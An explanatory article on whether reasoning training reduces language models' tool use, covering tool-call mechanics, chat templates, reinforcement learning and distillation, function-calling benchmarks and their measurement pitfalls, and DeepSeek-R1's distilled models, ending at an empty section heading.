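# Does reasoning training erode a language model's use of tools?

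## Reasoning training and tool calling

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot check the weather, run a program or open a file. Developers get around this with tool calls, which many sources call function calls. A tool call is structured model output that names an external function and its arguments. Surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

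Since late 2024, developers have also given many models reasoning training, which teaches a model to write a long chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it answers. They do this with reinforcement learning or by having one model imitate another that has already had this training. Scores in mathematics and programming rose a great deal, but some researchers have reported that the resulting models call tools less often, less correctly or at worse moments than the models they came from. The claim that reasoning training erodes tool use could mean three different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a tool call works and what the training rewards.

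### A tool call from start to finish

*Function Calling*, the Chinese company Alibaba's guide to its open Qwen models, works through an example. A user says that today is 30 September 2024 and asks for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow. The application offers two functions, `get_current_temperature` and `get_temperature_date`.

The application first describes both functions in the prompt using JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying the fields that data must have. Each description gives the function's name, a line on what it does, its parameters and their types, and which parameters are required. The prompt does not include the function's code. According to *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, the model relies on the names, types and written descriptions to pick a tool. A vague description can therefore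 lead a competent model to make a bad call.

Next the model writes. It can answer in ordinary words, or it can write a marker that opens a tool call, then a JSON object, then a marker that closes the call. For tomorrow's temperature the object looks like this:

`{"name": "get_temperature_date", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA, USA", "date": "2024-10-01"}}`

That line requires a little reasoning, because the user wrote "tomorrow" and the function needs a date in year-month-day form. In the guide's example, a Qwen3 model with thinking on works out the date in its chain of thought before it writes the call. With thinking off, it writes the call immediately and gets the same date.

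So far the model has only written text. The software around it, often called an orchestrator or harness, detects the markers, parses the JSON, finds the function with that name and runs it. It then appends the results (26.1 and 25.9 degrees here, both dummy values) to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then write another call or a final answer. An AI agent is essentially a model running in a loop like this. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, gives the whole loop in about a dozen lines of code, which keep running the model and executing its calls until it writes text with no call in it, then return that text.

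A model may answer from memory when it should have called a tool, call a function it wasn't given, leave out an argument, or drop a bracket from the JSON. According to Qwen's guide, developers should expect some malformed calls even with the right prompt format. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that production systems often add constrained decoding, which keeps the model from writing JSON that breaks the schema. Constrained decoding doesn't help when the model never starts a call. An application can also force a call, which is useful to researchers because a model that rarely calls tools on its own but does so correctly when forced still has the skill.

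### Chat templates and thinking modes

The model takes in one string of tokens, with no separate channel for the user, the tools or the chain of thought. The chat template, a short script that ships with the model, turns a conversation into that string and adds control tokens to mark where each participant's turn begins and ends.

Chat models expect different prompt formats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models built on Mistral-7B that use different markers for the user's turn, and warns that the wrong markers would make either one drastically worse. Tool-call formats also differ. Qwen3 puts a JSON object between tags. Gemma 4, as Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* shows, writes the function's name followed by arguments in braces, with special delimiters around each string, and an ordinary JSON parser would reject it. A tester who uses the wrong template can therefore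 record a collapse in tool use that has nothing to do with what the model learned.

Reasoning models add one more pair of markers, around the chain of thought. In Qwen3's format, the model's turn opens with a thinking block, followed by the answer or the tool calls. Tool results come back as a special kind of user message, according to *核心概念*, the core-concepts page of Qwen's documentation. The template normally deletes thinking from earlier turns to save space, and a tool result looks like the start of a new turn. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that the template therefore searches backwards for the latest user message that is not a tool result and keeps every thinking block after it, so the plan stays in context until the task is done.

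Long thinking also conflicts with one older way of calling tools. In formats modelled on ReAct, a 2022 method that interleaves reasoning with actions, the software runs a tool when the model outputs a stop word. Qwen's guide advises against such formats for reasoning models because the stop word may appear during the thinking.

Some models let the user switch thinking off. In Qwen3, a template setting does this by writing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues as if the thinking were over. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared the prompts for the two modes and found no other difference. The model's weights are also the same in both modes. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the larger models learned to respond to the switch when the developers fine-tuned them, after reasoning training, on a mixture of examples with thinking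 and examples with an empty block. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains.

Switching a Qwen3 model's thinking on or off while keeping the same tools measures how thinking while answering affects tool use. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the model has been through that training even when thinking is off, and any harm to its weights could show up in either mode.

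Turning thinking off can also move a model's reasoning into its answer instead of stopping it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge what models write with thinking off, and found explicit inference in 37% of Qwen3-32B's answers to multiple-choice questions and in more than 99% of its answers to open-ended ones. Some models, such as the later Qwen3-Thinking-2507, run only with thinking on.

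### Imitation, distillation and reinforcement

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reasoning training and most tool training come afterwards.

The simplest method at that stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, training minimises the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to that response. Developers exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss. In tool transcripts they also exclude the tool's output, so that the model learns to write calls rather than to guess what a weather service will reply. According to Lambert's textbook, SFT on tool transcripts teaches the basic format and the choice of tool.

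Developers make a distilled reasoning model by fine-tuning a model, the student, to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger reasoning model, the teacher. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish between the reasoning patterns and the knowledge that a teacher's text can carry. For tool use, it matters more whether the teacher's transcripts contain tool calls, because otherwise the student has none to copy. For their smaller models, the Qwen3 developers also used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

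In reinforcement learning, the model makes several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, rather than copying an example. A program scores each rollout, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning training, the problems have answers that a program can check, for example by matching a number or running code against tests. The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper describing a well-known open reasoning model, had one part for a correct answer and one for placing the thinking between the right markers. Neither part depended on how the model reached the answer. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome-only reward.

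DeepSeek's algorithm for turning these scores into changes to the model, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is now common. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and attempt $i$ receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of five attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.4, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2 \times 0.6^2 + 3 \times 0.4^2)/5} = \sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.6/0.49 \approx 1.22$, and each wrong one gets $-0.4/0.49 \approx -0.82$. Training then raises the probability of the text in the correct attempts and lowers it for the text in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model, and many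 versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. A good tool call in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of −0.82, like every other token in the attempt. The advantage is also relative to the group. If all five attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and, as Kim and colleagues note, the question has no influence on the update. Similarly, if none of the five attempts contains a tool call, the group provides no information about whether a call would have helped.

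### Reinforcement learning with and without tools

Reports of erosion come from both tool-free RL, where the model has no tools, and tool RL, where it may call tools while it works. Both are called "reasoning" training, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VerlTool*, set the two side by side. In tool-free RL an attempt is one unbroken stretch of model output, $\tau = \{y\}$. In tool RL it alternates:

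$$\tau = \{a_0, o_0, \dots, a_{n-1}, o_{n-1}, a_n\}$$

Each $a$ is text the model wrote, and each $o$ is what a tool returned. A stop token at the end of a stretch of model text, such as the tag that closes a block of Python, determines which tool the software runs. GRPO computes the advantage as before, but the training loss usually skips the $o$ segments because the model did not write them. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on them can make a run unstable. For tasks that take many steps in a changing environment, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the broader term agentic RL.

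A decline in tool use needs a different explanation depending on whether the model could call tools during RL. In tool-free RL, tool calls cannot earn reward, so a later decline would be a side effect of learning something else. Adding tool problems to the training might fix this. In tool RL, the model learns from its own attempts whether calling tools increases its reward. If it stops calling them partway through the run, the cause probably lies in the reward or in how those attempts went. Adding tool problems would not fix this, because the run already consists of them.

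A model can be trained in both reasoning and tool use. The Qwen3 developers ran reinforcement learning (RL) on 3,995 problems with checkable answers and, two stages later, another round that included multi-turn tool use with real execution. We can therefore infer little about a model's tool training from the label "reasoning model". Typical RL training has also changed. Lambert's lecture contrasts the mathematics RL of 2025, which needed only prompts and answer checkers, with the agentic RL of mid-2026, which needs containers, file systems and running services. The developers of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, created more than 51 million sandboxes while training it. Findings from models that practised mostly on mathematics may not apply to models trained in such environments.

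### Why a loss is possible in principle

Tool-free RL never rewards a tool call, so its reward would not reflect any decay in the model's ability to call tools. The lack of reward alone does not cause decay, but training on algebra could, because the same weights that produce a line of algebra also set the probability of the marker that opens a tool call. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if training makes the model more likely to continue in prose after reading a question, less probability remains for the marker. How far this effect spreads from mathematics prompts without tools to prompts that list tools is hard to predict from the algorithm, so it has to be measured.

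The general phenomenon is called catastrophic forgetting and has been studied since the 1980s. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give reason to expect less of it from reinforcement learning than from SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, RL left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them considerably. The KL divergence on the new task, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved from where they began, predicted the forgetting very well in a toy network ($R^2 = 0.96$) and less well in the language models (0.71). RL changes these probabilities less because it reweights text that the model already writes, whereas SFT can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have produced.

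By this reasoning, a distilled model runs a bigger risk of forgetting old skills than one trained directly by RL, at least when the teacher's writing is far from the student's own. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL did. But this evidence is indirect for tools, because none of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used to retest old skills required a tool call. They covered skills such as general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code writing. Long training runs may also drift further than short ones. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, over 10,400 steps in all. Their penalty for drifting therefore limited drift within each 400-step stretch but didn't tie the final model to the original.

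### Lost, never learned or not chosen

A reasoning model that does badly with tools may have lost the ability during training, meaning that an earlier version could write correct tool calls and the trained version cannot. To show this, a researcher has to test the model it was directly trained from under the same conditions, using the right template for each model.

The model may also **never have learned** to call tools. Some reasoning models start from a math-specialized model or a base model with little training beyond pretraining, and were never trained on tool transcripts. They look damaged next to a polished chat model of the same size because they lack its tool training. They were not trained from that chat model, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning training eroded their tool use.

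The remaining possibility is that the model **does not choose** to call the tool. It writes a valid call when an instruction or the software requires one, but rarely starts one when it is free to answer directly. This would be the easiest fault to fix, because changing the prompt might be enough. It would also be the easiest to mistake for a lost ability, because a test that only counts calls gives the same low number in both cases.

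A single model can show all three at once. It might have become somewhat less accurate at filling in arguments, never have learned to turn down a tool that does not fit the request, and work through a long multiplication itself when a code interpreter is available.

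## How a loss of tool use is measured

"Tool use" covers several quantities, and a single training run can push them in opposite directions. Five of them matter here:

- Call validity is the share of calls that software can parse, that name a tool on offer and that have correct arguments.
- The tool initiation rate is the share of answers (or of rollouts, during training) that contain at least one tool call.
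- Restraint is the share of cases in which the model declines to call a tool when none of the tools offered fits the request.
- Tool-conditioned accuracy is the share of correct final answers among the answers that used a tool.
- The gain from tools is accuracy with tools available minus accuracy with the tools taken away.

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies visual agents whose tool use rises or falls during training. It tracks all of these measures except validity and restraint.

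An invented example shows how far measures of tool use can diverge. A researcher gives a model 1,000 questions and a code interpreter, once before reasoning training and once after. The researcher also gives it 100 requests that no available tool fits.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool initiation rate | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Call validity | 90% | 98% |
| Restraint | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
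| Tool-conditioned accuracy | 420 of 600 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Accuracy when the model makes no call | 240 of 400 (60%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Overall accuracy, tools available | 66% | 82% |
| Overall accuracy, tools removed | 60% | 80% |
| Gain from tools | 6 points | 2 points |

Counting the calls would show that tool use fell by two thirds, but checking them would show an improvement. Tool-conditioned accuracy is especially hard to interpret because the model chooses which questions to call the tool on. After training, it gets 90% right with a call and 80% without, but the interpreter may not account for that ten-point difference, since the model may have called it on easier questions.

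### The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

Much of the published evidence on call validity comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Each single-turn item gives the model a request and one or more function descriptions. "Simple" items require one call to one function. "Multiple" items include several functions, only one of which fits the request. "Parallel" items require several calls at once, such as getting the weather in two cities. "Irrelevance" items include no function that fits, so the correct response contains no call.

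For most single-turn items, the scorer parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of code, without running it. The scorer then compares the function name and arguments with a reference answer and the function's specification. The "non-live" items come from the benchmark's developers and the "live" items from users. *STAR* (2026) explains that the live items are meant to reduce the risk that models have already seen the test data.

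The current version, version 4, adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format, according to *BFCL-v4*, from the documentation of the testing library EvalScope. Overall scores are therefore hard to compare across papers. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports six groups of results and the official average, which is not their simple mean, while *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) averages three groups equally. *Agent-Reflex* also notes that a model can score near the maximum on non-live items and still fail multi-turn ones.

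The separate groups are more informative because fine-tuning can affect them differently. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one fine-tuned model lost 57 points of accuracy on non-live calls but gained 7 points on non-live irrelevance. A second model, fine-tuned on a cleaned dataset, came within 3.3 points of its starting model on non-live calls, but its irrelevance score fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. A model that never called a tool would get a perfect irrelevance score, so a rise in that score means little without the accuracy on requests that need a call.

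BFCL's multi-turn part uses a scripted user and a simulated environment, such as a file system or a stock-trading account. Its 800 items in version 4 fall into four categories of 200. The first provides all the information the model needs, and the second does the same in a long context. The third withholds a function on one turn, and the fourth withholds a value that the user should have supplied. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined the scorer. After each turn, the scorer compares the state of the model's environment with that of a reference solution and checks that the model has obtained the same information. An item fails at once if the model makes no call on a turn where the reference solution has one.

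When a turn is missing information, the model should ask for it. The reference solution for that turn is empty and the scorer skips it, so asking scores no better than guessing. If the model asks again on the next turn instead of acting, it fails the item. Liu and Han found 223 pairs of turns that differed only in whether the information was present, and checked whether each model tried to change the environment. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. This was the best combined result of seven models, but GPT-5.4 ranked sixth by official score on the same items. When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in how well it told the two kinds of turn apart. If reasoning training makes a model more inclined to ask questions,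 its multi-turn score could fall for that reason alone.

The scorer also makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 200 of one model's BFCL results and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. The scorer had marked some results as failures because of differences in punctuation or in parts of the environment unrelated to the request.

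### τ-bench and τ²-bench

τ-bench measures whether an agent finishes a customer's task, which may take many calls. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database, and the scorer checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended it. The successor keeps the original domains, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too. The agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

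Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks with no customer and gave the agent all the tools. Its success rate was around 20 points higher than when it had to guide a customer. A model that gets worse only when it has to guide a customer may therefore have a problem with communication rather than with tool calls.

Many papers report pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If a model had an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If that chance fell to 77%, its pass^4 would be about 35%, so a drop of 3 percentage points in single-attempt success would lower pass^4 by about 6.

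Success on τ-bench is a poor substitute for counting calls, because an agent can pass by doing nothing. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted to return two orders and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the answer key expected an unchanged database. Malformed calls can also disappear from the results. *MAD-OPD* (2026) excludes episodes that crash, including those crashed by a malformed call, and accepts a run if at least 90% of episodes finish normally. Under that rule, a model could keep the same score even if its calls started crashing one episode in ten.

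The tasks have also changed. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra, the company that makes the benchmarks, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from before and after training should therefore come from the same version of the tasks.

### Separating the tool's effect from the model's own improvement

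In the invented example, the gain from tools fell from six points to two. The model could have become worse at using the interpreter, or it could have needed the interpreter less. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method to distinguish these explanations, MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two vision-language models with outcome-only rewards and a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They tested 21 checkpoints of each model with and without the tool.

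Write $Acc_w(t)$ for accuracy at checkpoint $t$ with the tool available, $Acc_{wo}(t)$ for accuracy without it, and $G(t)$ for the first minus the second. The change in accuracy since the start of training then splits into two parts:

$$Acc_w(t) - Acc_w(0) = [Acc_{wo}(t) - Acc_{wo}(0)] + [G(t) - G(0)]$$

The first bracket is the model's own improvement, and the second is the change in the tool's contribution. In the invented example, the model improves by 20 points on its own and the tool's contribution falls by 4 points, which gives the 16-point rise.

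MED then sorts the questions by whether the model gets them right without the tool, and looks at what happens to each one when the tool is available. These invented counts fit the earlier table:

| Result without the tool | What happens with the tool available | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Model calls it and gets the answer right (call gain) | 150 | 65 |
| Wrong | Model makes no call but gets the answer right (schema gain) | 10 | 10 |
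| Right | Model calls it and gets the answer wrong (call harm) | 30 | 5 |
| Right | Model makes no call but gets the answer wrong (schema harm) | 70 | 50 |
| | Gains minus harms | 60 | 20 |

The schema is the tool's description in the prompt, which can affect an answer even when the model doesn't use the tool. These labels don't prove cause, because if the researcher samples answers at random, some will flip between right and wrong by chance, and MED will count those flips as gains or harms. Ma and colleagues avoided most chance flips by always taking the model's most probable next token.

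Finally, each term is a product of three factors. For call gain they are the share of questions that the model fails without the tool, how often it calls the tool on those questions, and how often those calls lead to a right answer:

$$\text{before: } 0.40 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.150 \qquad \text{after: } 0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.81 \approx 0.065$$

Call gain fell by more than half even though a larger share of calls succeeded. Part of the fall is harmless, because the model has fewer failures left to correct. It is more worrying that the model's call rate on questions it can't answer alone fell from 0.75 to 0.40.

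In the real experiment, the tool accounted for about 30% of the total movement in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with the crop tool, and about 22% for Qwen3-VL, which had some. Harms fell in both models, while call gain levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL. The gap $G(t)$ narrowed in Qwen3-VL, but its accuracy with the tool kept rising. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend less on the tool rather than forgetting how to use it, which seems right to me only for average accuracy.

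Researchers inspected 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong throughout and on which the final model made no tool call. They judged that it should have called the tool on 82 of them.

The result also depends on how the researcher removes the tool. Before training, Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% with no tool description in the prompt, and 40.0% with the description present but calls forbidden. Using the second figure as the baseline would add 13 points to the tool's apparent benefit. Ma and colleagues used the first as their baseline and checked it by training a second copy of each model without the tool. The two copies of Qwen3-VL reached almost the same accuracy without the tool, 67.8% and 68.1%. The study covers only one tool, but MED requires just the paired tests and a record of which answers contained a call, so it would work equally well for a code interpreter.

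### Comparing checkpoints of one model

A sound test covers the final model, the model it was trained from, and several checkpoints saved during reasoning training. The checkpoints show whether tool use declined gradually or suddenly. They also help identify the cause when developers train in several stages, because the decline may come from a later round of fine-tuning.

A comparison between checkpoints should keep everything else the same, including the requests, tool descriptions, parser, token budget and sampling settings. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* does this well, running every checkpoint with the same prompts and parser on one fixed version of the BFCL code, at a temperature of 0.6 and with at most 8,192 new tokens.

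Testing each checkpoint with tools available, with tools removed, and with a forced tool call helps show whether the model has lost the ability to use tools, never learned it, or has it but doesn't use it. If forced calls are valid early in training but invalid later, that suggests the model has lost the ability.

However, a forced-call test can overstate a model's ability to use tools if it also constrains the output. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B programming problems and a tool for testing code. In 22 of 100 cases, the model called the function it was supposed to write instead of the testing tool. A strict mode that prevents invalid calls during generation reduced this to zero without changing the model's weights, so the improvement came from the constraint.

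### Faults that look like erosion

The largest false readings of lost tool use come from the parser. Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BFCL's simple Python items with the configuration recommended in the Qwen2.5 family's documentation, and it scored 0.00. With a template and parser made for the Coder model, the same weights scored 0.96. Across 200 items from two BFCL categories, replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196. In the failing setup, the server reported no errors and returned an empty list of calls, as it would if the model had made none.

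A broken parser can even make a better model look as bad as a weaker one. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, unparsed calls appeared in 0 of every 100 responses from the smallest model, rising to 80 from the largest, yet the server reported zero calls for all five. The same fault can distort a training log. Two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in the parser recorded 10 and 16,844 tool executions. Anyone who reports a collapse in the initiation rate should therefore keep the raw text and search it for calls.

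Native calling and calling by prompt are also different tests. In native calling, the model writes calls in the format it was trained on, and the server extracts them. In calling by prompt, the prompt describes a format, and the test software extracts the calls from the model's ordinary text. With the repaired parser, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62 of Wang and Sang's 100 programming problems by native calling and 74 with a ReAct prompt. If one paper tests the original model by prompt and another tests its reasoning version natively, a gap of that size could come entirely from the calling method.

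Long thinking can also use up a model's tokens before it makes the tool call. Wang and Sang had to turn off thinking in Qwen3 for this reason, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, warns that one popular server for Apple computers stops at 512 tokens by default. Giving reasoning models a generous limit solves only part of the problem. In the benchmark that Roig (2025) analyses in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, thinking models get a context of 128,000 tokens and unlimited output, while the others get a context of 32,000 tokens and 8,000 tokens of output per round. These limits are sensible for finding each model's best performance, but they mean that the budget changes along with the model. A researcher can run both models at several limits and report how many answers each limit cut off.

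Leitch's benchmark, which asks models to extract diagrams of cause and effect from text and return them as JSON, also contains a fault that produced no error message. The test software labelled its instructions with the role "developer" instead of "system". The chat template of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, did not support that role and dropped all of these instructions. The model passed 10 of 53 tests, and Leitch excluded it from the main ranking.

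This test didn't involve tool calling, and Leitch attributes most of the failures to the model copying an example of an empty diagram from a long prompt, rather than to the missing system prompt. The two faults probably affected different runs, since a model that never received the system prompt could not have copied an example from it. Still, many applications put tool descriptions or instructions for calling them in the system message, and a model that never receives them will look as if it has stopped using tools. Printing the final input string after the template has run would reveal this in a minute.

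Comparing a reasoning model with the wrong starting model can make it look as if training reduced tool use when it didn't, even if the rest of the setup is sound. Under the same template and parser, Wang and Sang's server extracted calls from 88 of 100 responses by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from none by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Someone who compared a reasoning model built on the Coder model with the Instruct model could mistake this existing gap for a loss caused by reasoning training.

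Avoiding tools isn't unique to reasoning models. Roig read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases, all with thinking off, and found that they sometimes guessed an answer when a suitable tool was available. A reasoning model that does this may have already done it before its reasoning training.

### How many test items are needed

Small declines are easy to confuse with chance. If a model succeeds on a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of that proportion is

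$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model succeeds on 80% of the 200 items in a BFCL multi-turn category, the standard error is 2.8 points and the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points. At the same success rate, the margin for the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench is about 11 points.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. If each model gets its own set of items, the number needed per model is

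$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

That is about 2,900 items per model, far more than τ²-bench contains.

Giving both models the same items usually reduces the number of items needed, because many are easy or hard for both. The number needed then depends on how many items change result. If 6% go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the net fall is still three points, but about 780 items are enough to detect it. The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's, which compares the number of changes in each direction. In Wang and Sang's experiment, repairing the parser turned 16 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures out of 100 problems. That nine-point improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.093$).

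Scoring errors further increase the number of test items needed. If a scorer gave the wrong verdict on a random 20% of items, matching the disagreement rate in the BFCL audit, a true fall from 80% to 77% would appear as a fall from 68% to 66.2%. Detecting this smaller fall would take about 10,700 items per model if each model were tested on a separate set. This is only a rough guide because real scoring errors aren't random, and some will affect both models equally.

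Adding test items doesn't show whether a second training run would have ended the same way. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* repeats the training with different random seeds and averages the results, which is expensive for a large model. Most developers release only one finished model, so outsiders can measure whether that model declined but can't tell how much of the decline was due to chance in training.

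## DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, its researchers wrote that the model fell short of DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model from the month before, in function calling, multi-turn conversation, complex role-playing and JSON output. They planned to study whether long chains of thought could help with these tasks. In the revised paper, which *Nature* published later that year, they list structured output and tool use as limitations and expect the next version of the model to fix them.

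The January paper reports no function-calling score alongside this remark. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists BFCL version 3 scores of 56.9 for R1 and 57.6 for V3. That gap is too small to mean much, because even on 5,000 independent items, each score would have a standard error of 0.7 points, as large as the gap.

The two scores may also come from different ways of calling tools. For some of the models compared with Qwen3, the Qwen team used the higher of two scores on the public leaderboard, one for native calling and one for calling by prompt. It tested models missing from the leaderboard by prompt only. R1 could be clearly worse than V3 at native calling but about as good when a prompt spells out the format, and using the higher score would hide that difference. So DeepSeek's remark and the Qwen team's numbers can both be right.

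### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, so comparing them is not a before-and-after test of reasoning training.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long chains of thought, then ran tool-free RL on mathematics, code, science and logic. They used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only those with correct answers. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly taken from V3's own fine-tuning data. They then trained the original V3-Base on all 800,000 examples for two epochs and finished with a second round of RL.

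The released R1's weights therefore never went through the first round of RL. If that round damaged tool calling, the damage could have reached R1 only through text that the RL-trained model wrote. The 800,000 examples are a more likely source of any damage. DeepSeek doesn't mention tool transcripts in its description of them. The developers also discarded chains of thought containing code blocks because they were hard to read, but code blocks are the text that most resembles a call to a code interpreter. V3's fine-tuning data may have included function calls, but DeepSeek doesn't list them among the kinds of data it reused.

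R1's weakness in function calling therefore seems more likely to come from a lack of tool training than from damage done by reasoning training. The paper describes the data only briefly, though, so it may have included a few tool examples. The second round of RL could also have done some harm, since it mixed reasoning problems with general requests and, as far as the paper describes it, offered no tools.

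R1 fixed 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for V3. This doesn't show whether reasoning training eroded R1's use of tools, because DeepSeek ran the test with Agentless, a framework that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps and gives it no tools to choose from.

Some weak evidence suggests that R1 leaves available tools unused. In *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling*, an undergraduate dissertation at the National University of Singapore, Zhang (2025) had R1 write code for business optimization problems, such as how many printers of each type a factory should make. More than 65% of the errors that Zhang classed as hallucinations were "attribute errors", often wrong or made-up functions in the solver's code library. Zhang then gave R1 a tool for looking up the library's documentation, but the errors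 continued when R1 didn't consult the tool or misread what it returned. Zhang partly attributed this to overconfidence. Asking R1 to review its own output worked better, raising accuracy on one benchmark from 78.8% to 92.3%.

A model that could call a tool but tended not to would behave this way. But Zhang evaluated only R1, so V3 might have ignored the documentation just as often.

### Scores of the distilled models

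Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. DeepSeek did not train them with RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has BFCL v3 scores for four of them and for instruction-tuned models of the same size and family, which their developers fine-tuned to follow requests in a chat. The starting checkpoints in this table come from DeepSeek's paper.

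| Distilled model | Starting checkpoint | BFCL v3 | Instruction-tuned counterpart | BFCL v3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 53.5 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 49.5 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.0 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 47.8 | 33.8 |

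On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same distilled models beat the same counterparts by 10 to 34 points. Together, the two results could be read as a trade-off in which the models became better at mathematics but worse at using tools.

The testing method could account for a few points of the gap. A model on the BFCL leaderboard could get the better of two scores, while a model not on it got only one score, from prompting. If the distilled models were not on the leaderboard, the comparison favoured their counterparts. This difference in testing seems unlikely to explain a 9-point gap and can hardly explain a 30-point one.

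### The starting checkpoints

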